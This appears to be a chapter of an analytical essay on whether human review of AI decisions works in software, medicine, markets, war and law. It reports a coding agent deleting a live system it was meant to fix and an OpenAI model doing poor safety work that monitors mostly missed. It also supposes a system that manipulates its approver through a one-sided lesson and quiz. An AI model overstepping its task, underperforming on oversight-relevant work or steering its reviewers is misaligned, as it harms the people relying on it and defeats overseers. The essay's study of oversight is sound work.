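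Part of the purchasing plan could have a specification of this kind. The hospital could require that the total stay within budget, that every essential medicine have two suppliers and that no delivery exceed the space in the warehouse. A program could check all of this without anyone reading the reasons for the plan. Given a forecast of next year's demand, Lean could even certify that no cheaper plan meets the requirements. But it could not certify that the forecast is right or that the requirements cover everything the hospital cares about. For example, a plan could meet the two-supplier requirement even if both suppliers depend on the same factory.

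A system that pursued the wrong goal could also do the most harm in whatever the specification left out. A certificate that the plan met an incomplete specification might harm the manager more than no certificate if she stopped reading once the checks had passed. Most decisions in business and government are closer to the dialysis contract than to a theorem. People disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and they often discover what they left out of the requirements only when something goes wrong.

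Mathematics may also make progress in AI look safer than it is in other fields. The Leiden Declaration points out that developers like training on mathematics because computers can check formal proofs, which provides almost unlimited feedback without human effort. Developers hope that this ability will extend to general reasoning. If it does, systems will apply it to hiring, lending and war, where there is no proof checker to verify their conclusions.

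Mathematicians also had the advantage of time. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, and this did no harm. The institute could take as long as it liked to assess the proof, whereas the manager has only until Friday, when the suppliers will withdraw their offers.

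## People reviewing AI in software, medicine, markets and war

Few organisations can take as long over a decision as the Clay Institute. Software companies, clinics, stock exchanges and armies have had to decide how much human review to keep as machines took over more of the work. Their choices are the most direct evidence about the institution assumption, which is that organisations will let decisions they cannot understand take effect. The evidence is imperfect because a competent person with enough time could follow most of these decisions. It shows what organisations do when review is slow or expensive, but they might behave differently if review were impossible.

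### Software: more code and thinner review

A programmer who wants to change a company's software submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed edits. By custom, a second programmer reads and approves it before it joins the shared code, so that person is in the loop. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this custom at a software company whose chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

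| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests had tripled while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the earlier percentages hold for early 2025, about nine times as many pull requests as before got no human review. The number that received a written comment rose by only about two-thirds, so people were reading a smaller share of the code, though not less in total.

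Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, as would be expected if thinner review had let many more bad ones through. The number of reversals (reverts) grew, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. Developers were also not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain.

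That caution is right, because people revert a change only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that change. Users notice a crash whether or not anyone reviewed the code, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The flat revert rate is therefore good evidence about faults that show quickly but weak evidence about the rest. It also can't show whether human review was worth the effort, because automated reviewers took over part of the job during the same period and nobody planted errors to see which kind of reviewer caught more.

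People stopped reviewing some changes because there were too many, not because the code was opaque. AI-written code is ordinary code, and the people who reviewed it engaged with it. Among changes of similar size by the same author, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Late in the study, the company began letting automated review approve some changes with no person involved, though it could have hired more reviewers or accepted fewer changes instead.

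Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had also fallen, to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes probably contained AI-written code that left no trace, but reviewers with too much to read may have paid less attention to everyone's work.

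*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes to open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Contributors who had no ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members, the opposite of what one would expect. These contributors may have been proposing smaller and safer changes, which would explain part of the difference.

### Approving an agent's next step

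Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before they delete a file or run a command. Anthropic has reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the requests, though people often cite such figures as proof. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reader would approve 93 as well. To find out how many requests people approve unread, Anthropic would have to plant some harmful ones.

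Other figures Anthropic published in February 2026 are more informative. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance (being in the loop) toward intervening when needed (being on the loop), and the interruptions suggest that at least some of them were watching. Stepping in when something looks wrong may be better oversight than clicking "yes" dozens of times an hour, if the person knows what the agent is supposed to be doing.

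Human review only works if the reviewer can step in before the damage is done. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud-computing business that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which took a service down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an employee had broader access than intended, and then made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would also require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, after a series of failures on its shopping site. Amazon disputed how much AI had to do with those failures.

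Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, conclude that oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and unintentionally hand over authority. These conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, but they fit the review figures above. Amazon's response is evidence that oversight can recover, though the conditions were favourable because the failure was obvious within hours, it cost money, and engineers could work out what had happened.

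People still catch things that automated safeguards miss. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test computer were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door that somebody had hidden in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems include. Automated tests had not stopped it. Staff at OpenAI likewise noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research, which the company's monitors had mostly missed. Both discoveries began with an odd result, but Freund could confirm his suspicion by reading the code, while the OpenAI staff had no equally reliable text to check.

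### Medicine: a planned exit from the loop

At the software company, people left the loop because they had too much to review. The American state of Utah has instead written down in advance when people will leave it. In October 2026 it became the first state to let an AI system prescribe medicines without a doctor writing the prescription. Acne patients scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health and enter their medical history. The system scores their acne from clear to severe and picks one of eight creams and gels.

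Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physician review in the Utah pilot has three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports a sample of at least 10%, checked monthly, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly sampling.

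The physician therefore starts in the loop, then checks each decision after it has taken effect, and finally judges the system by its results. Nolla's plan sets these stages by number of patients, but the state's general policy is that results have to justify each move. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a system ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, and one that misses its benchmark does not advance. For Legion Health, whose system renews existing prescriptions, the office requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

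An earlier pilot shows how slowly this can go. Doctronic's system, which also renews prescriptions, went live in January 2026, and a physician still reviewed every case during the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for that period. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They held back the other 9%, or six or seven of every 100 requests, because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and the physicians considered nearly a third of these referrals overcautious.

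Those six or seven are what the human reviewers added, but nobody knows how many of the patients would otherwise have been harmed. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as minor to moderate risks at worst. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

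The state has also made it harder for Doctronic to advance. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of protest, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and wanted the pilot suspended. The state kept the pilot going but removed two drugs from the list. It also now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before Doctronic can advance, instead of 250 in total. Nolla met the board before its application was approved, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. The state tightened its rules before any known disaster and despite commercial pressure, which counts against the institution assumption, although the stakes were modest.

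A physician and an AI system can agree and both be wrong. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians judged from information that the system had gathered. If the system never asked about a new symptom, the physician might not know about it either and approve the renewal as the system recommended. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. A better test would have some physicians examine the patient separately and decide before seeing the system's recommendation.

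Rare mistakes are also unlikely to appear in a small number of cases. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000. There is a 90% chance of no such mistake among the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance of none among the first 500. Once physicians check only a tenth of the prescriptions, they have a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular mistake, although a fault that recurs will eventually appear in their sample.

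This may be good enough for acne cream, because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients check in every week. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would cause more serious harm or harm that is harder to undo. The earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile follows the same reasoning. Unlike Nolla, the hospital's purchasing manager does not get regular results that arrive quickly and have mild consequences.

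Here too, opacity has little to do with why the physician leaves the loop, since a dermatologist could look at the same photographs and form an opinion. But a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month. Nolla says Utah patients wait an average of 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the director of the state's AI office on long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers.

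Every prescription in the pilot will carry a physician's name, but in the last stage up to 90% will go out without that physician having seen them. This oversight is nominal for a single patient, but it could be effective for the system as a whole if the physician studies the sampled prescriptions seriously and can halt the pilot. Liability for mistakes gives the physician a reason to take the review seriously.

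Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged pilots make human review occasional. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without the same scrutiny as before. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Results from 500 adults with acne would not be evidence about younger patients or birth control, so each extension would have to start again with a physician approving every prescription.

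### Markets: stopping without understanding

Financial markets went through this change decades ago. People on a trading floor once agreed on each price. Programs now place most orders, often within thousandths of a second, and traders choose the programs and set their limits. Firms took people out of the loop for speed, since a firm that waited for someone to approve each trade would lose the price to a rival. The developers of a trading program can usually explain what it does, but it is much harder to follow how thousands of programs affect one another.

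On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described the sequence in a joint report that September. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, had taken the firm more than five hours.

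While the program was still selling, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price then steadied and began to rise, but individual shares kept falling a little longer. The Dow Jones index reached its low, down nearly 1,000 points, a minute or two after the halt, and some shares sold for a penny. Nobody yet knew what had gone wrong. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and researchers continued to dispute how much that one seller had mattered.

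This five-second halt broke a loop between machines, but it was too short for a person to decide anything. Later rules give people more time. Trading in an individual share now stops for five minutes after a sharp move. Trading across the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Traders can use these pauses, known as circuit breakers, to look for news, withdraw orders or switch off a faulty program. In 2010 the exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, so some decisions could be reversed after they had taken effect.

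Circuit breakers give people time and a way to change the outcome, two of the conditions for effective oversight, without requiring anyone to understand each trade. They are practical because the trigger is a single number that everyone can see and a short halt does little harm. They also apply to all competitors at once, so no firm loses business by stopping, which removes the pressure that keeps companies going in Critch's story. The hospital could do something similar by pausing any purchasing plan that moved more than a fifth of its spending to one supplier. The manager could enforce that rule without reading the 4,000 pages, though it would catch only plans that exceeded the limit.

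Circuit breakers have a mixed record. They halted the whole American market four times in March 2020, and it reopened in working order each time. On 24 August 2015, though, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder to value funds that held those shares. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after traders apparently rushed to sell before it could trigger.

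A trading pause also depends on the problem showing up in the price. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Employees had the authority to stop the system, but nobody acted on the emails because the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

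### War: twenty seconds for a target

Armed forces describe the human decision to attack as the safeguard against mistakes by machines. The 20-second figure for that decision comes from an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. In it, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

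One of the officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check was mainly to make sure the target was a man. According to the article, staff had examined several hundred of the system's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and judged about 90% correct. The army then approved the system for general use. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

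The Israeli army rejected this account in a reply that *The Guardian* printed. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and it called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own directives.

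The two accounts contradict each other about what the system did, but less clearly about the review, since an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. The 20-second figure rests on what a few people remember about one step in a longer process, so it can't show how long a typical review took. But the six insiders had little to gain from describing their own work this way. Review logs would show how long the reviews took, but neither side has published any.

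If the account is accurate, the day was long enough for longer checks, since reviewing 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. Other duties may have filled the officers' time, but they also described constant pressure to supply more targets. The army had widened its aim from senior commanders to low-ranking fighters, and only a machine could produce a list that long. The volume of targets created by this policy seems to have undermined human review more than opacity did, because an analyst could have looked at the intelligence behind a name.

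American officers describe a milder form of the same change. In 2024 a targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the Maven system, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. According to the same article, soldiers recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time and the system about 60% of the time, so the faster process relied on the less accurate of the two. These figures come from exercises, and developers have since had time to improve the system.

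Air defence operators have even less time to review a machine's output. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators had the authority to hold fire but very little time to question the classification.

A person with equally little time can still catch a machine's error. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, and its automatic checks rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He could not examine the system's processing, but he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as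 launches. Petrov could overrule an opaque warning because he had other evidence about the same question, while an officer who checks only whether a target is male has almost none. Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, so another officer with the same facts might have passed it on.

### Which cases become public

Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s. Most successful reviews never become public. A programmer who stops a bad change, for example, leaves at most a comment in a file. An outage or a wrongly chosen target is much more likely to reach a newspaper, so nobody can work out how often human review succeeds by counting well-known cases. Some failures stay hidden as well. The sources of the Lavender article spoke anonymously, and the software company let researchers use its data only if they did not name it. The Utah pilots are unusual because companies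 must report their systems' performance to the state every month. Other organisations could record every refusal by a reviewer and follow up to see whether it was worthwhile.

The choice of tasks also biases the evidence. Utah began with acne creams and repeat prescriptions because mistakes there do little harm, and software companies can undo most changes in minutes. Good results after people stopped reviewing the AI's work in these cases are weak evidence about decisions whose effects appear slowly. The targeting cases involve irreversible harm, but nobody outside the armed forces can measure the results.

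In all four fields, people stopped reviewing decisions that a specialist could have followed. Legible reasoning therefore won't keep people in the loop by itself, because an organisation short of time or money may not pay anyone to read it. It does help engineers or regulators find out afterwards what went wrong, and an organisation that skips review today may be counting on that. If the reasoning were opaque, the organisation could no longer count on it and might respond by keeping more control in advance, but none of these cases can show whether it would.

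*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) contrasts older police systems, such as face matching, with general-purpose language models. A face-matching system has a measurable error rate because its developers fixed in advance what counts as a correct match. There is no such standard for a language model's summary of an investigation. The summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the model may have left out a relevant fact or given it too little weight. Relins and Birks argue that a human reviewer is a weak safeguard here, since the model has already done the analysis that the reviewer would need to do. They want police forces to pause operational use until better evidence exists. An officer can read and understand such a summary in two minutes, but would have to go back to the file to discover that it omits a witness.

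## What rules requiring a human decision have achieved

Shortages of time and money pushed people out of review in software, medicine and war. A law could counter this by forbidding organisations to act until a person has decided. It could require that the person be present, be competent, or understand the decision, and each requirement is harder to check than the one before. An inspector can confirm presence from a signature and competence from training records, but would have to examine the person to confirm understanding.

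### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

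The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because a bank can have an employee sign each refusal and then say that a person decided. The German credit agency SCHUFA similarly argued that its customers made the actual decisions. It had supplied negative information about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

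The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the judgment, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor. The court ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. Had the court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not have the information.

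In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority and ignored formal authority. This is good evidence that a court can treat a decision as automated even when a human signs it. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement alone doesn't settle that question. The process was also slow. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and the court ruled in December 2023, by which time SCHUFA said it had already deleted the disputed score.

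Article 22 mainly requires a person to be present. Official European guidance from 2018 also requires the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision. Neither requires the reviewer to understand the score, and OQ's bank could not have understood it while the weights were secret. Chiodo and colleagues think SCHUFA could have stayed within the law if its system had put questions to a person during the assessment. The questions would help only if the person knew enough to answer them.

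### The right to an explanation

A later case concerned what the rejected person may find out. An Austrian mobile phone company turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated their credit too low. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen, requires a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied".

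SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, but that saying how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. A company can do this even with a neural network that nobody can interpret, for example by rerunning an application with an income €300 a month higher and checking whether the decision changes. A regulator can repeat the test. But a system with 200 inputs allows many true statements of this kind, and the company chooses which to give, so it might tell an applicant about her income when her postcode mattered more.

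This right requires that the rejected customer understand the decision afterwards, but no employee has to understand it before the refusal goes out. The ruling could still become a serious obstacle to opaque reasoning. If judges take "actually applied" literally, a company that cannot state its system's principles may have to stop using the system for such decisions. SCHUFA's case did not test this, because SCHUFA knew its formula and was keeping it secret.

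### The AI Act's postponed overseer

The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the EU law by saying that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

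These articles come closer than Article 22 to requiring effective oversight, but a person can understand a system's limitations without understanding its decisions. For example, a recruiter may know that a system is less accurate for people with career breaks but not know why it rejected a particular applicant.

Article 14 has no results yet because it does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the law will generally cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their design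 later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to public authorities. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside Article 14 by not significantly changing its design.

Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that lawmakers rushed the delay through because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the amendment did little except give Brussels more time. The delay gives some support to the institution assumption, since economic pressure helped weaken the rule before anyone had to obey it. But lawmakers chose to keep the requirement and set fixed dates for it.

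Regulators will have trouble enforcing Article 14 of the AI Act once it applies. It says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the developer, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. They argue that this organisation should share the duty, which the text does not say outright. Excessive reliance on the machine is also hard to prove. One bad approval is not enough evidence, so an investigator would need a series of decisions, or time stamps showing how long each took.

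The investigator would also need to know what the reviewer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose developer promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so women's rate is 75% of men's. A reviewer who accepts this list may have deferred to the machine, or may have sensibly judged that a difference of one person proves nothing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is effective.

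The Act's coverage also has a gap. A developer can exempt a system on the high-risk list from the article on what human review requires by declaring, before the system goes on sale, that it poses no significant risk. The developer makes this judgement itself. It can do so, for instance, if the system only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption.

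An organisation that fully complies with the EU's AI Act could still break the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a trained overseer's decisions can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if they still rest decisively on the machine's output.

The purchasing manager would probably get no help from either law. Her plan concerns suppliers and equipment, so Article 22 does not cover it, and ordinary purchasing is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. Both laws protect individuals from decisions about them. The scenario in which people lose control also involves decisions about factories, investments and contracts, which can affect everyone without being about any particular person.

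### Human judgement over force

For weapons, the best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often think it does. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The human judgement may come earlier, when a commander decides where to release the weapon, for how long and against what.

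The directive is more specific about competence, requiring training, realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive a review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The directive does not require anyone to understand why a weapon selected a particular target.

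"Appropriate" is vague partly because no single standard would suit both an air defence crew with seconds to decide and a commander who may have days to plan a raid. But the vagueness also makes violations hard to identify. Spending 20 seconds on each target, as Israeli officers described, would not clearly break a rule worded this way. The department does not normally publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often one has stopped a weapon. Its leaders can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

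### Forty-one policies and one assumption

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green found that all of these approaches rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they cannot do.

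The second flaw is that, by promising a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider risk scores from COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion helped make the secret formula acceptable, though nobody had shown that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

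Green's study reviews the text of 41 policies alongside research on how people use algorithms. It did not count the errors that officials caught under those policies, so it cannot show that every policy failed. Some reviewers do help, since people outperformed the system in some experiments. Green's main point still holds, because a government that relies on human oversight should have evidence that the oversight works.

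Green would therefore require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision at all and that evidence supports whatever human oversight it proposes. The agency could go ahead only if its case passed a democratic public review. Before buying a system that produces long plans, the hospital would have to test whether its purchasing managers can find flaws planted in such plans.

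Green's proposal moves the work to a time when people can still do it and takes the burden off the person with the Friday deadline. But the evidence would go out of date whenever the vendor retrained its system. The proposal also does not cover private companies, which are less suited to public review than a benefits agency is. And if the tests showed that nobody could oversee an excellent but opaque system, the agency would have to reject it or argue openly for using it without a reviewer. Green's procedure would make that choice visible but would not guarantee that people stay in the loop.

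### The person who absorbs the blame

When nominal oversight of an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for an accident over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

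Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a collision in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle, driving itself with an employee at the wheel, killed a woman crossing the road. The employee had had nothing to do but watch for 19 minutes. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a pedestrian crossing. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. Prosecutors charged the employee, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and brought no charges against Uber.

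The employee might have braked in time if she had been watching the road, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Uber, though, had designed a job that demanded constant attention and gave her almost nothing to attend to. Blaming only her leaves other companies free to design the same job.

Chiodo and colleagues want courts to divide responsibility more carefully, using British asbestos cases as a model. When nobody could tell which of several employers had caused a worker's cancer, judges ruled in 2006 that each must pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament soon made each employer liable for the whole amount in cases of that disease. Under a similar rule, a hospital and its vendor could not escape the cost of a disastrous contract by pointing to the purchasing manager's signature. They would have a financial reason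 to find out whether her review worked.

### Approval after a quiz

One of the proposals considered here directly requires human understanding. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggests building capable AI systems that ask for human approval before any consequential act, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. Before pressing "OK", the person would have to understand the reasons for the act and its benefits and drawbacks, so the system might have to teach her the background and even quiz her.

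Schulman calls this a leash, though the system would enforce the limit on itself. He thinks developers could begin now, because an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password also protects its user from fraud. He describes the idea as preliminary and "deeply flawed".

The cost of requiring human approval depends on how long it takes to teach the approver and how many acts count as consequential. Suppose one approval takes five hours. Someone working 40 hours a week could approve eight acts, so a company with 400 a week would need 50 approvers. If the company raised the threshold so that only one act in ten counted, it would need five. But it might then split a large purchase into small ones that fall below the threshold. The delay may cost more than the salaries, since a rival that doesn't require approval could act within the hour.

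Schulman expects "a lot of pressure to get rid of this" for that reason. He thinks a more serious objection is that regulators, once involved, will come under pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. His example is New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Every occupation could ask for similar protection, and the public would lose many of the benefits of AI.

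Schulman's proposal starts from a future in which AI systems basically do what people intend, so it faces a further difficulty if the goal assumption is true. A system with the goal of getting its plan approved would write both the lesson and the quiz. The purchasing manager could correctly answer every question about the case for the dialysis contract and never learn the case against it. Someone independent would have to set the quiz. A rival system could teach the objections, but that would bring back the problems of debate. If the communication assumption holds, no honest lesson could prepare her to pass in time, and the proposal would block the plan. It is meant to do so, but a hospital under pressure would most want an exception in that situation.

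### Promises between governments

A national rule does not bind foreign competitors, so several governments have begun to discuss human control with each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

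China's phrase therefore appears in one government's own summary, but the military commitment has not been put in writing. An earlier, narrower promise has been. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. None of these texts is a treaty, and none provides for inspections.

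On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, but no text exists yet.

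Some of the Compact's subjects are easier to verify than others. Independent testers could report whether a company had let them examine its models. Disclosure is partly verifiable, because an unreported incident that later comes to light reveals the breach. Human oversight of military decisions is much harder to verify. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but inspecting a drone would not establish whether it will wait for an officer's approval before attacking, because its owner can quickly change the software setting that controls this. Decision logs would help, but no army is likely to show a rival its targeting records, and a log can record an approval without showing whether the officer understood what they were approving. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced after an earlier summit in September is more modest but easier to verify, since each side will find out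 whether the other answers.

### Why some rules last

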